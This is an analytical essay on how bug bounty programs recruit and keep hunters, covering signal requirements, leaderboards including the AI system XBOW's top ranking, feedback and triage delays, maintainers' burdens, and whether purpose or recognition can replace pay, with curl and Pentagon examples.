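GitHub also introduced a signal requirement on its public program to reduce low-effort and AI-generated reports. Jarom Brown, an engineer on its bounty team, described a sharp rise in reports that either had no working demonstration or covered findings on GitHub's ineligible list, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub revamps bug bounty program with new VIP tier, payout changes*. GitHub marks reports in known ineligible categories as "not applicable", which lowers the sender's signal, rather than "informative", which would not.

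GitHub told newcomers they could submit up to four reports while they established a record. Under the current rules in HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions*, hunters get only three trial reports in total, shared across every program whose signal requirement they don't meet. A newcomer who has used two elsewhere has one left for GitHub. Any valid report restores all three immediately, but a hunter who uses them up without success has to wait up to 90 days for more. Some programs don't accept trial reports at all.

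HackerOne calculates signal only after more than three closed reports, so four submissions could have been just enough to establish a signal score. With three, a newcomer has to get a report accepted or build a record elsewhere, such as in a vulnerability disclosure program, a channel for reporting flaws that normally pays nothing. Some of the unpaid work on HackerOne may therefore be done to qualify for paid work later, and it would be a mistake to count all of it as evidence that hunters don't need money.

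Organizations have good reason to impose these limits. The security team of Node.js, open-source software for running JavaScript outside a browser, began requiring a signal of 1 after receiving over 30 reports in a month, more than it could handle. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, reports that HackerOne's volume in the third quarter of 2026 was 130% higher than a year before. HackerOne now also checks hunters' identities before they can submit to bounty programs, which should make it harder to get another three trial reports by opening a new account. Still, a signal requirement is a poor way to retain beginners, because it protects the attention experienced hunters get by limiting how often new ones can try.

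### Do awards and rankings sustain effort?

The clearest experimental evidence is about recognition on Wikipedia, where editors can thank each other with a "barnstar", a small picture posted on the recipient's page. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, gave barnstars to a random subset of the most productive 1% of editors. The recipients were then 60% more productive than a control group who received nothing. Because they were chosen at random, the difference can't be explained by recipients having been more dedicated to begin with.

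Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested whether a symbolic award would keep newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia active. In an experiment with about 4,000 newcomers, a randomly chosen group received the award. They were about 20% more likely than the others to be active in the following month, and some of the effect lasted for the four quarters she followed. Most newcomers used pseudonyms, so the award can't have helped their careers much.

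These are good reasons to take recognition seriously, especially for beginners. They are weak evidence about rankings, because nobody lost a place when someone else got an award. Wikipedia's editors are also unpaid and can always find something to improve, while a bounty hunter may want to continue but find nothing for weeks. A thank-you might also seem slight beside a $1,000 bounty. The closest equivalent to these awards in a bounty program would be a prompt public acknowledgment of a first valid report. I expect this would help, but probably by less than 20%.

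Public counters can also change behavior, though not always for the better. GitHub's profile pages used to show how many days in a row a developer had contributed code, until GitHub removed the counter without warning in 2016. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2021) reports that long streaks then became less common, weekend activity fell, and there were fewer days on which a developer made exactly one contribution.

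The fall in one-contribution days suggests that some developers had been doing token work to keep their streaks going. In a bounty program, a hunter might similarly submit trivial reports to hold a place on the leaderboard. These may do more harm than trivial code changes, which make little work for others, because someone has to triage every report. But a streak depends only on the developer's own activity, so the study doesn't show what happens to people who lose to a rival.

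*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analyzed 9,661 software contests on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete for prizes. Adding competitors reduced everyone's incentive to make an effort, but made it more likely that someone would produce an exceptional solution. When it was unclear which approach would work, the second effect was stronger, and larger contests had better winning solutions.

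An organizer who mainly wants one brilliant finding might accept a crowded competition that discourages most entrants, but one who wants people to keep coming back has more reason to worry about discouraging them. TopCoder's contestants, however, all worked on the same problem for a limited time, whereas several bounty hunters can find different flaws and all get paid. Rivalry between hunters is therefore probably weaker, except where they are likely to report the same flaw.

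None of this establishes that a ranking keeps hunters in a program. HackerOne could test this with its own records by comparing hunters who finish just inside the top 100 with those who finish just outside. The two groups should be almost equally skilled, so a difference in how long they continued would be some evidence that the ranking affects retention. HackerOne would still need to account for any extra invitations that the higher-placed hunters received.

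### Leaders nobody can catch

An all-time ranking offers little to someone who joined last month. HackerOne's main remedy is to also rank users by quarter and by year, and on a 90-day leaderboard that continuously drops old activity. These rankings remove the advantage of having started earlier, but a beginner still gains little from them if the same 20 more skilled people lead every quarter.

Separate divisions address the difference in skill more directly. HackerOne's *Leaderboards* lists rankings by country, type of flaw and type of system, and one called Up and Comers for hunters who submitted their first valid report in the last 90 days. A hunter who specializes in one type of flaw might rank near the top for that type without placing in the overall ranking. The TopCoder results somewhat support this approach, since smaller fields of competitors reduced effort less.

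The Up and Comers list drops newcomers after 90 days, however, so someone can lead it on day 89 and have only established hunters to compete against on day 91. This is about when a program would most like to persuade that person to continue. An intermediate division for a hunter's first year might work better, or an invitation to a private program after day 90.

### Points for volume

Ines's lead in reputation shows why a program might want to give severe flaws more weight. Platforms vary widely in how much more they give. On HackerOne, a valid report earns 57 points if it receives the largest bounty and 17 if it receives the smallest, a ratio of just over 3 to 1. HackenProof, another platform, awards 10 points for a resolved low-severity report and 100 for a critical one, according to its *Points Guide*. GitHub's public payouts for low and critical reports differ by 40 to 1.

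Ranking by money, as Google and Microsoft do, therefore probably discourages volume more than most points systems do. If Ines's valid reports were all low-severity, she would earn 240 report points on HackenProof to Tom's 500, before bonuses. She would earn nothing in HackerOne's ranking for critical reputation, which counts only high and critical flaws.

But beginners mostly find small flaws, so the more heavily a ranking weights critical ones, the further beginners fall behind the leaders. Weighting the overall ranking heavily makes sense only if beginners have some other form of recognition, such as Microsoft's unranked mentions. Signal is a gentler correction, because a careful beginner who reports four small but genuine flaws can have the same perfect 7 as an expert.

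### When a company's software takes first place

In June 2025, an AI system called XBOW ranked first in the US by reputation on HackerOne. The Star's *One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot* (2025) reports that no company's AI product had done this before. The startup behind it, also called XBOW, sells automated penetration testing, or breaking into customers' systems with their permission to test them. The startup announced $75 million in new funding around the same time, and the rank was presumably more useful to it as advertising than as a way to get invitations.

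XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* explains how the system climbed the leaderboard. Software first read the rules of many bounty programs and scored possible targets so that XBOW could focus on the most promising ones. The system then looked for flaws, and automated "validators" checked what it found. For a flaw that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser, for example, a validator opened the page and checked whether the code ran. XBOW's security team reviewed the reports before submission, as HackerOne required.

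XBOW's own figures show that programs had accepted about 41% of its nearly 1,060 submissions, with 130 resolved and 303 triaged. Another 208 were duplicates, 209 were informative and 36 were not applicable. Most of the rest were still waiting for a decision. These figures contradict XBOW's claim that program owners confirmed every submission as a real security issue.

The difference would hardly affect HackerOne's scores. Signal ignores duplicates and informative reports, and it also leaves out not-applicable reports that hunters close themselves, as XBOW's team did with most of its own. Under the current rules, XBOW's signal would be at least 4.4 even if all 36 not-applicable reports counted against it and none of the 303 triaged reports counted in its favor. This is well above the level that HackerOne says only a minority of active hunters reach. A system can therefore send hundreds of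 duplicates and informative reports and still score very well on signal, which is meant to measure how reliable a hunter's reports are.

Programs had accepted 433 reports, and XBOW says that program owners rated 54 of its findings from the previous 90 days critical and 242 high, so the result can't be dismissed as spam. But the ranking gave an advantage to a system that can test thousands of websites at once. For a person who hunts in the evenings, losing to a funded company's software is less likely to be an incentive to improve than losing to a better hunter.

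Prins wrote in *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity* that hunters had asked for the leaderboard to change, and promised that HackerOne would separate individuals from companies. In August 2025, HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* introduced separate views for individual hunters and "AI-powered collectives". HackerOne now separates them by legal status. Under the rules in its *Researcher Business Accounts*, anyone doing security research as a company needs a business account with a visible label, and the leaderboard shows only individuals by default.

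This restores a contest between people, although Prins told the reporter in 2025 that nearly all human hunters already used AI in their work. HackerOne has no separate registration for AI agents, so someone who runs one alone still appears among the individuals. HackerOne could hardly enforce a ban on AI assistance, and programs that want flaws found have little reason to ask for one. A business label also doesn't address the remaining inequality between individuals who can afford a lot of computing and those who can't.

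## Feedback: prompt replies, reasons for decisions and published reports

Levermore's "feedback and interaction" could mean a quick acknowledgment, a decision with reasons, news of the fix, or the chance to learn from other hunters' published reports. These take very different amounts of effort. Software can acknowledge a report within seconds, but someone who understands the system has to spend time reaching a decision and explaining it.

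### What hunters mean by a slow reply

Poor responsiveness was the top challenge in the survey for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, with a worth of 0.130. Dissatisfaction with responses, such as a lower reward than expected, was second at 0.120, and unclear scope was third at 0.082. On these figures, a hunter would rate poor responsiveness above disappointing responses only 52% of the time. A program that replies quickly but with decisions hunters think are unfair would therefore address only one of their two main complaints.

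Of the 24 hunters interviewed, 17 talked about what makes a response timely, but they had different delays in mind. Five meant the time until payment. Others named the first reply, the decision on severity, or the fix. Akgul and colleagues conclude that programs should improve all of these. Doing so is expensive, and a program that can't afford it might start with payment, for example by paying hunters when it confirms a flaw instead of after the repair.

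Platforms don't necessarily measure the delay that hunters care about. In an analysis of nearly 100,000 reports, HackerOne said its rating of programs' "response efficiency" depended mainly on the time from submission to resolution, with less weight on the first response, triage and the bounty. A program that paid within a week but took six months to fix a flaw could score badly even if many of its hunters were happy.

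A good average response time can also hide the worst cases. According to HackerOne's *Key Findings From The Hacker-Powered Security Report*, programs took six days on average to send a first response in 2017, down from seven in 2016. But five of the interviewees described managers who never answered. One said that some programs close valid reports as "not applicable" without giving a reason, then ignore the hunter's comments. An average first-response time would not show this, because the program did respond once.

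Some hunters accept delays if they know what is happening. Four interviewees wanted frequent updates when payment was late, and one said such delays were acceptable as long as the updates kept coming. Akgul and colleagues think more staff would improve responsiveness the most, and recommend regular updates as the cheaper option. An update can be as short as "we are still waiting for the developers", which shows the hunter that nobody has forgotten the report.

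Slow repairs affect hunters, even though only one interviewee judged timeliness by how soon the program produced a fix. Six interviewees blamed slow repairs for duplicate reports. The person answering hunters may also have little to tell them while pressing the developers for a fix.

### Decisions that hunters dispute

Sixteen of the 24 interviewees recalled disagreeing with a program's evaluation of a report. They usually disagreed about whether the flaw was valid, how severe it was, whether it was a duplicate, or whether they could publish it. Eight said managers had misunderstood reports because they read carelessly or lacked technical knowledge. Five suspected that companies trick hunters to avoid paying. One of them described a program that asked for more information, fixed the flaw, lowered its severity rating and the reward, and then stopped replying.

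These are the hunters' accounts, and managers might describe the same events differently. Six interviewees also said that hunters' reports can be unclear, and one admitted to sometimes forgetting to read the whole scope before submitting.

Giving reasons should help most when hunters can't check a decision themselves, as when a program marks a report as a duplicate. Four interviewees said that being added to the original report, even without payment, reassured them that the managers weren't lying. Adding them takes the program little effort, and the security risk is fairly small because the second hunter already knows about the flaw, although the first report may contain details they missed.

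If a hunter and a program can't agree, the hunter can ask the platform to mediate. The platform can talk to both sides but generally can't overrule the program. Five interviewees had found mediation useful, mostly for explaining a technical point to a manager who hadn't understood it. Eight were critical. Four of them thought platforms favor the companies that pay them, and two had asked for mediation and got no response. Another hunter got a reply every two weeks, which was as often as the platform let hunters ask.

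This split makes sense because mediators can clear up a misunderstanding but can do little about a company that understands the report and refuses to pay. Akgul and colleagues suggest that platforms regularly publish figures on mediation outcomes, insure hunters against programs that reject the result, or even set the final payments themselves. Setting payments would help hunters most, but clients would probably resist losing control of their bounty budgets.

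Opinions of platform triage were also mixed. In the survey, hunters rated it the least useful of 13 platform features, with a worth of 0.023. But five interviewees had good experiences with platform triagers, who specialize in dealing with hunters. One said the triagers made it easier to trust decisions the hunter disagreed with. Two others saw them as an unnecessary barrier between hunters and the team that fixes the flaw. A program that outsources triage may therefore reply faster, but hunters could find it harder to reach anyone who can settle a technical question.

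Two interviewees said they might not report a potential flaw if they expected an argument over scope. Another said that exploiting flaws becomes more tempting when programs are frustrating to deal with. Three interviews are too few to show how common this is. But withheld reports don't appear in a program's records, so managers who see fewer disputes may think relations with hunters have improved when the hunters who used to argue have stopped reporting.

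Programs can avoid some disputes. Akgul and colleagues recommend clear scopes and reward tables, perhaps with examples of published flaws and what the program paid for them. They also suggest listing common out-of-scope submissions. This takes some work at the start, but the program should then have fewer decisions to defend.

### Learning from other people's reports

Published reports were the interviewees' most common way of learning, mentioned by 18 of the 24. Nine said the reports show how another hunter approached a problem. In the survey, access to published reports ranked third among the platform features, with a worth of 0.137, while platforms' own learning materials ranked 11th, with 0.047.

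Ten of the interviewed hunters also used these reports to choose programs, and three of them looked particularly at the quality of triage. A published exchange shows whether a program answers questions and explains its decisions, which hunters would otherwise learn only by submitting a report of their own. This gives programs that treat hunters well a reason to publish.

But when hunters chose where to work, they gave little weight to whether a program allows publication. It tied for 11th out of 15 reasons, with a worth of 0.027. Hunters seem to want many published reports without much caring which programs provide them. A hunter can use lessons from one company's reports on another company's systems. Publishing may therefore help keep people in bounty hunting while doing much less for the program that publishes.

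Google is about to publish more. Its Chrome browser program already releases all reported security vulnerabilities after a time. Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces that its main program, which covers Google and its parent company Alphabet, will automatically publish reports that meet these conditions:

- the hunter submits the report on or after December 1, 2026
- Google pays at least $10,000 for it
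- at least 30 days have passed since the fix, and at least seven since Google issued the reward and notified the hunter
- the report does not come from a special event or grant that may involve unreleased products

Hunters can remain anonymous and propose edits before publication. Google expects the first reports to appear in early 2027 and hopes other companies will publish all the reports they reward.

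The $10,000 threshold means hunters will see some of the best work, but not the smaller flaws that beginners are more likely to find. They also won't see rejected reports, which could teach them what Google doesn't accept. And because reports are published at least a month after the fix, hunters can't use them to check whether someone has already reported an unfixed flaw.

The policy could even produce more duplicates. Four interviewees said that hunters reuse attacks from published reports on other programs, and one said everyone tries to score with the same issue. Google says it wants both AI agents and people to learn from the reports, and an agent may be able to try a published attack on many systems within hours. A beginner who reads the same report over a weekend could easily submit bugs that have already been reported.

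### Does feedback bring people back?

The platforms say prompt replies help keep researchers. In a later part of its series on the security report, HackerOne claims that a fast response and good communication make hunters want to work with a program again. Its evidence is the productivity of repeat hunters, which doesn't show that prompt replies made them return. Bugcrowd asked a group of hunters to name their favorite program and explain why. Responsiveness was the most common reason after high rewards and difficult targets, which modestly supports the claim.

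No independent study appears to have tested whether hunters return more often after a quick reply. Companies have the records to test this. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), for example, uses Google's internal data to study a major increase in the company's rewards in July 2024. A similar study of feedback could use delays unrelated to a report's quality, such as those caused by a triager's vacation. If hunters whose reports arrived during the vacation came back less often, the delay would be a likely cause.

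The closest experiments come from other online communities. On Wikipedia, editors can "revert" a change, which undoes it and often wastes the work that went into it. Halfaker, Song and colleagues (2011), in *NICE*, first looked at a random sample of 10,000 edits. After adjusting for experience and some other differences, they found that editors whose work was reverted later made about one fewer edit a day.

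They then tried to make reverts less discouraging by changing what the reverting editor saw. One version of their tool displayed a warning if the person about to lose work was a newcomer with fewer than 100 edits. Another added a box for sending that person a message. They randomly gave some volunteers one of these features, while a control group got neither. After two months, everyone outside the control group got both. The analysis covered 26 reverting editors and about 500 people whose work they undid.

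When the reverting editor had seen only the warning, newcomers were 20 percentage points less likely to cut back substantially on editing articles over the next month. With both the warning and the message box, the difference was 13 points and only marginally significant. The message box alone had no clear effect on newcomers' overall activity, and the quality of their later edits was more likely to fall. More experienced editors tended to do better work under every version, but they were less likely to increase their activity under the combined one.

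This evidence is encouraging but fragile. Only 34 newcomers were in the group with the warning alone, so 20 points amounts to about seven people. Halfaker and colleagues also made many comparisons, across different parts of Wikipedia and levels of experience, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, a bounty platform could easily try something similar by telling triagers when they are about to reject a hunter's first report.

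In a more recent study, *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) found that positive feedback had a small effect on a site where volunteers answer each other's questions. An upvote made people 6.3% more likely to ask another question within four weeks and 12.9% more likely to answer someone else's. A second upvote had no additional effect. This suggests that a program should show some appreciation for every good report before giving extra praise to its top researchers.

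Upvotes affected answering partly by making a question more visible, which a private reply to a hunter would not do. Visibility mattered little for asking again, so that smaller effect, 6%, is the better guide for bounties. A thank-you may have even less effect when the hunter is mainly waiting to hear about the money.

But most feedback in a bounty program is bad news. *The effect of negative feedback on motivation*, a meta-analysis of 79 studies of children and adults, found that criticism reduces people's interest in a task and their sense of competence compared with praise. The effect was much smaller compared with neutral feedback or none. Criticism also seemed to do less harm if it explained how to improve or measured the work against a fixed standard instead of other people's performance.

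This suggests that a program can give reasons for rejecting a report without discouraging the hunter much more than silence would. From "This attack needs administrator access, which our rules exclude", the hunter learns which rule applied and what to do differently next time, neither of which is clear from a bare "not applicable". A kind but vague reply could be worse in the long run, since the hunter may make the same mistake and lose more reputation points.

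More activity after criticism isn't always a sign of motivation. In *Effects of Collective Socialization on Newcomers' Response to Feedback in Online Communities*, Tausczik, Farzan and colleagues (2018) observed students who edited Wikipedia for a class. Those who worked fairly independently made more edits after criticism, presumably to correct their errors, while those with support from their peers did not. Similarly, a hunter who sends three more messages after a rejection may be fixing the report or arguing about it, with no plans to submit another.

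### Why prompt replies are expensive

If prompt, reasoned replies are so popular, it may seem odd that programs don't simply provide them. Part of the explanation is that waiting times rise much faster than the number of reports. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a report's arrival to a decision is

average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

where capacity is the number of reports the staff can handle in a week and arrivals is the average number they receive. Suppose they can handle 50. The table gives times in working days, with five to a week.

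| Reports arriving per week | Average time to a decision | Average number of undecided reports |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 40 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 45 | 1 day | 9 |
| 48 | 2.5 days | 24 |
| 49 | 5 days | 49 |

When arrivals rise 20%, from 40 to 48 reports a week, the average wait becomes five times as long. Reports arrive unevenly, and staff can't use idle time on a quiet Monday to handle a rush on Thursday. At 40 arrivals, they have room for ten extra reports a week and soon clear a backlog, but at 48 they have room for only two and may still be working through it when the next rush comes. At 50 or more arrivals, the backlog grows without limit.

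In the model, reports arrive independently at a steady average rate, handling times vary randomly around a fixed average (following an exponential distribution), and the team works through a single queue in order, one report at a time. Nobody works late or rushes a decision. The exact multiple depends on these assumptions. For instance, if five people each handle ten reports a week from a shared queue, the same increase makes the average time about 3.5 times as long.

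Some of the model's assumptions make its predicted waits too short, because reports come in bursts, such as after a launch, which lengthen the queue. Others make the predicted waits too long, because busy staff can save time by writing shorter replies. Hunters would then wait less but get fewer reasons, so response times would make the service look better than it is. Programs also tend to handle serious flaws first, so minor reports, which are mostly what beginners send, wait even longer.

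Small changes can also shorten waits a great deal when a team is close to its limit. If the team receiving 48 reports a week could discourage three of them, the average wait would fall from 2.5 days to one. Hiring enough help to handle three more a week would have the same effect.

### More reports, and longer ones

By 2026, some programs were receiving far more reports that waste a team's time. Google says it now gets 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long, because hunters use AI agents to find flaws and write them up. Google doesn't give the total number of reports, which may have grown less than duplicates did. For example, if one report in ten was a duplicate in 2023 and the number of other reports stayed the same, the total would now be 2.4 times as large.

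Longer reports make the problem worse because a team can handle fewer of them. In the example above, if each report took 5% longer to handle, capacity would fall from 50 a week to less than 48, and the team receiving 48 would never catch up. Software can also do some of the triage, such as grouping likely duplicates, so the overall effect on waiting times is uncertain.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has responded by asking hunters for more proof. Under its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026), a report qualifies for a bounty only if it includes a simple, reproducible test case, such as an attack that triggers an error in a special build of Firefox that detects misuse of memory. Reports without credible evidence get a much lower priority. Mozilla expects to fix bugs and pay hunters faster by spending less time on theoretical concerns.

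This seems a fair bargain for most hunters who have found a real flaw, since running a test is quicker than working out whether an argument is right. It also keeps the program open to newcomers with no record, unlike GitHub's signal requirement. But hunters who find a real flaw that is hard to reproduce may put in several days of extra work and still have nothing that qualifies.

Mozilla also extended to seven days the period reserved for its own automated tools to find flaws, after more duplicate reports came in and some hunters found flaws before the tools did. It acknowledges that this might affect more reports than before, but hopes to steer people toward original research. The change may do that, but it also makes hunters compete with tools they can't see, and losing a bounty to the company's own software could be even harder to accept than losing it to another hunter. It would help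 if Mozilla showed such hunters evidence of what its tools had found.

### The people on the other side of the queue

Many open-source maintainers, who look after freely available software, can't hire a triage team. In *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports*, Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2025) adapted the methods Akgul and colleagues had used with hunters. They collected lists of benefits and challenges from 51 maintainers and ratings from 90, and interviewed 17. Of the 90, 62 had no security background and 60 worked on projects without sponsorship or public funding.

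Most of the maintainers had dealt with huntr, a platform that paid hunters for flaws in other people's open-source projects. The maintainers had to review the reports but didn't pay the bounties. They rated these 12 challenges, of which the table shows six:

| Challenge for maintainers | Rank | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Hunters focus on money or public credit instead of security | 1 | 0.141 |
| Pressure to review reports quickly | 2 | 0.113 |
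| Overstated severity | 4 | 0.096 |
| Low-quality reports or spam | 5 | 0.094 |
| Duplicates | 11 | 0.043 |
| Lack of communication | 12 | 0.038 |

Hunters rated slow replies as their worst problem, while maintainers rated the pressure to reply as their second worst and poor communication as their least serious. The two sides therefore seem to want opposite things, though the surveys covered different programs. One maintainer worried that a hunter who got no immediate reply might publish or exploit the flaw. Others said that they had limited time for the whole project and that security reports would cut into family time.

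The interviews show how easily disputes over severity arise. Eleven of the 17 maintainers had received reports that overstated how serious a flaw was. Seven described attacks that worked only if the attacker already had administrator access. One said that some hunters select the maximum on every severity scale to see whether the rating is accepted. A hunter who overrated a flaw by mistake might see the corrected score as a trick to reduce the bounty.

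All 17 maintainers wanted to make time for reports of genuine flaws, and some said that reports had uncovered bugs up to ten years old. In the first survey, ten maintainers wanted platforms to require a working demonstration, as Mozilla now does. Hunters also sometimes stopped replying, which seven interviewees said made flaws harder to fix.

Ayala and colleagues collected their data between January and May 2024, before much of the growth that Google describes, so duplicates might rank higher today. Some projects have gone further than asking for proof. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, for example, stopped paying for reports.

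Two interviewees said that when maintainers ignore duplicate reports, they are more likely to receive another copy. One of them recommended telling hunters at the start how long a decision may take. This adds little work for reviewers, and a hunter who expects to wait three weeks has less reason to send a reminder after three days.

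## Ethical purpose, and recognition in place of pay

Levermore's third item is an explanation of the concerns behind the work and the ethical reasons for doing it. In a security bounty, the most useful explanation would cover whom the flaw could have harmed and what changed because of the report. A hospital might tell a hunter that the flaw exposed 40,000 patient records, that its engineers fixed it on Tuesday, and that they found no sign in the logs that anyone had exploited it.

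Explaining the ethical purpose of the work takes little effort, so a program that already pays has few reasons not to try it. Whether a good cause or public credit can replace payment is less clear. The US Defense Department and the open-source project curl both receive many reports without paying for them, but their experience is better evidence about unpaid work than about the effect of a good explanation.

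### Purpose, publicity and safe harbor

Publicity means crediting the hunter where others can see it, such as in a security advisory or on a thank-you page. A hunter can enjoy that credit without caring who was at risk, and one who insists on anonymity can still be glad to have protected someone. Advisories often describe a flaw's effects and name its finder together, so it is hard to tell from a program's records whether hunters are motivated by the credit or by protecting people.

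Testing a system without its owner's permission can be a crime in many countries, and a company that receives an unwelcome report may threaten to sue the hunter. A safe harbor removes the threat of a lawsuit from that company, but it doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies whose servers the hunter touches by accident.

Of the 24 hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 16 called programs without safe harbor risky, and six would not consider one. Four avoided only companies that had already sued hunters. Eight could recall cases of legal action. In the larger survey, safe harbor ranked fifth among 15 reasons for choosing a program, yet legal threats ranked second to last among 16 challenges. Both rankings make sense if hunters mostly work in programs that already protect them and so seldom face legal threats.

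Two interviewees also valued safe harbor, a promise not to sue hunters, as a sign that hunters are not malicious. An organizer who praises hunters for protecting the public but won't make that promise will have trouble convincing anyone, so safe harbor is closer to a precondition for an ethical appeal than an example of one.

### Why an explanation might lead to more work

The argument for explaining purpose holds only if hunters care about the people at risk, believe the explanation, and search longer or more carefully because they care.

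Hunters care somewhat about doing good, although altruism ranked only eighth of ten benefits in the survey. One interviewee reported flaws regardless of payment because "I just want to make companies secure." Hunters like this hardly need persuading, so explaining a flaw's consequences is more useful for those who would care but can't see them. There are probably many such hunters, since outsiders often don't know what data a server holds or who depends on it.

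Whether hunters believe the explanation depends largely on what the organization does next. If it tells them that their reports protect patients and then leaves a serious flaw open for six months, they have good reason to doubt the claim. Some flaws do little harm to the public. A bug that lets customers reuse a discount code mostly hurts the shop, and if the shop calls it a public danger, hunters will be less likely to believe its warnings about real dangers.

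The third premise is the weakest. A hunter decides whether to spend another Saturday searching and, after finding a flaw, whether to report it. Concern for victims directly affects the decision to report, because those people stay exposed if the hunter keeps quiet or sells the flaw. During the search, the hunter doesn't yet know whether there is anything to protect them from. An explanation could therefore make hunters more likely to report what they find without making them search any longer.

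### Experiments with paid online workers

The closest experimental evidence comes from online marketplaces where people do small tasks for small payments. For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), Chandler and Kapelner hired about 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to do the same task, labeling medical images. Some workers were told that they were marking tumor cells to help medical researchers. A control group was given no explanation. A third group was also given no explanation, and was told that its labels would be discarded.

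Workers who knew the purpose were more likely to take part, and they labeled more images than the control group. The quality of their work did not change significantly. Those who expected their labels to be thrown away labeled about as many images as the control group but labeled them less well.

More work of the same quality would both help and burden a program whose staff already can't keep up with reports. The result for discarded work may be more useful to such a program. A hunter who waits weeks for a reply and gets only a one-word status may reasonably suspect that nobody used the report. If hunters react as these workers did, they will keep submitting but take less care, which is about the worst outcome for triage staff.

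A good cause can also motivate people when it is unrelated to their task. Burbano (2019), in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, ran experiments on two online labor platforms and found that a message about the employer's charitable giving made workers more willing to do extra work. The effect was largest among workers who already cared most about helping others, which fits the first premise.

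In an earlier study, *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) recruited workers for short jobs, told some of them about the employer's social responsibility, and recorded the lowest payment they would accept. In the first experiment, the information lowered the average amount workers asked for only marginally, but the highest performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have demanded. In the second, workers who received the information bid 44% less on average for the same job.

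Workers may prefer responsible employers out of self-interest rather than altruism. Burbano told Columbia Business School that even purely self-interested people have this preference, because an employer that treats the community well is more likely to treat its workers well. In a bounty program, a message about protecting the public might similarly reassure hunters that they will be paid. Its effect would then fade once hunters knew from experience how the program treated people, so the message would be more useful for recruiting hunters than for keeping them.

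A message about doing good can also make people behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni hired more than 3,000 workers and found that 20% more of them shirked their main duty when the job came with a socially responsible cause. They suspect moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to do something bad. Shirking is probably less of a danger in bounty programs, because a hunter who finds nothing earns nothing. But a hunter who feels virtuous about helping a hospital might feel entitled to exaggerate a flaw.

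The jobs in these experiments were short, so the results can't show whether a sense of purpose lasts. Workers also got paid whether or not they received the message, so the experiments mostly tested adding purpose to pay. Burbano's wage experiments come closest to testing whether purpose can replace pay, but workers in them still asked for money, though less of it.

### The Pentagon's paid and unpaid programs

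In spring 2016, the US Defense Department paid hunters to test five of its public websites in an event called Hack the Pentagon. It received 138 valid, unique reports in under a month, by its count, and paid hunters about $75,000 for them. That November, the department opened a vulnerability disclosure program, which accepts reports all year and pays nothing. Its Cyber Crime Center (DC3) runs the program.

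DC3's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) counts 58,436 vulnerabilities since launch, from roughly 5,000 researchers. That count seems to include reports that required no repair, because the department had resolved only a little over 27,000 when it processed its 50,000th report in early 2024, according to SC Media. Still, the average of about a dozen reports per person suggests that some researchers kept submitting them without pay, even if a small group sent most of them.

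Purpose may be one reason hunters take part in the Defense Department's program. DC3's web page *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* explains that service members, their families and veterans depend on the department's systems, and that the program should ultimately help it defend the country. Hunters who don't care about this also have reasons to take part. An interviewee in Akgul and colleagues' study gave the department as an example of a large scope with many chances to find flaws. The program also runs on HackerOne, where valid reports help newcomers qualify for paid work.

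Spare time seems to have made a large difference to the number of reports. The program's director told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it had processed about 300 reports a month before the pandemic, 900 to 1,200 in fiscal 2020, and 2,000 in fiscal 2021. She attributed the rise to hackers being stuck at home, and the number later fell back to its earlier level. The program paid nothing throughout and the department's mission stayed the same, so neither pay nor purpose probably explains the rise.

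The unpaid disclosure program resolved an average of about ten flaws a day up to early 2024, while the first Hack the Pentagon produced about six valid reports a day. The paid event covered only five websites, so the difference doesn't show that unpaid hunting works better. Paying for a short event lets the department direct many people to the same few systems at once, whereas the disclosure program, as DC3 points out, collects reports continuously.

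The department evidently still wants paid events as well as unpaid reports. After the office behind Hack the Pentagon closed, DC3 took over the events and has requested funding for them in the fiscal 2028 budget. It would have little reason to do so if unpaid reports were a full substitute.

### What happened when curl stopped paying

The curl project, whose data-transfer software has perhaps 30 billion installations, by contrast stopped paying for vulnerability reports. Its bounty program ran from April 2019 to January 2026 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to its founder, Daniel Stenberg. In the earlier years, more than 15% of submissions were real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in plausible-looking nonsense written by AI. Stenberg hoped that ending the rewards would remove the incentive to make things up.

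At first this seemed to work. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, wrote that reports had "dried out substantially" by late February, but he wasn't sure why, because curl had moved from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. The project returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that by April reports were arriving faster than ever and most were good. The latest figures are in Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*.

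| Period | Payment and channel | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Bounties, HackerOne | More than double the rate of earlier years; under 5% confirmed |
| February 2026 | No bounties, GitHub | Far fewer |
| March and April 2026 | No bounties, HackerOne | About double the 2025 rate; 15–16% confirmed |
| May 2026 | No bounties, HackerOne | Four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day |
| Late October 2026 | No bounties, HackerOne | About ten a day for several days |

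The number of real vulnerabilities rose even faster than the number of reports. In 2025, curl confirmed fewer than five of every 100 reports. In the time it took to receive those 100, curl would have received about 200 at the spring 2026 rate and confirmed at least 30. That is a sixfold increase in confirmed reports, at a time when curl offered no money for them.

The reports probably improved mostly because AI tools had become much better at finding real flaws, rather than because the bounty ended. Stenberg says that almost every report now involves AI. When he asked other open-source projects whether they saw the same trend, more than 25 confirmed it, including Firefox, for which Mozilla still pays bounties.

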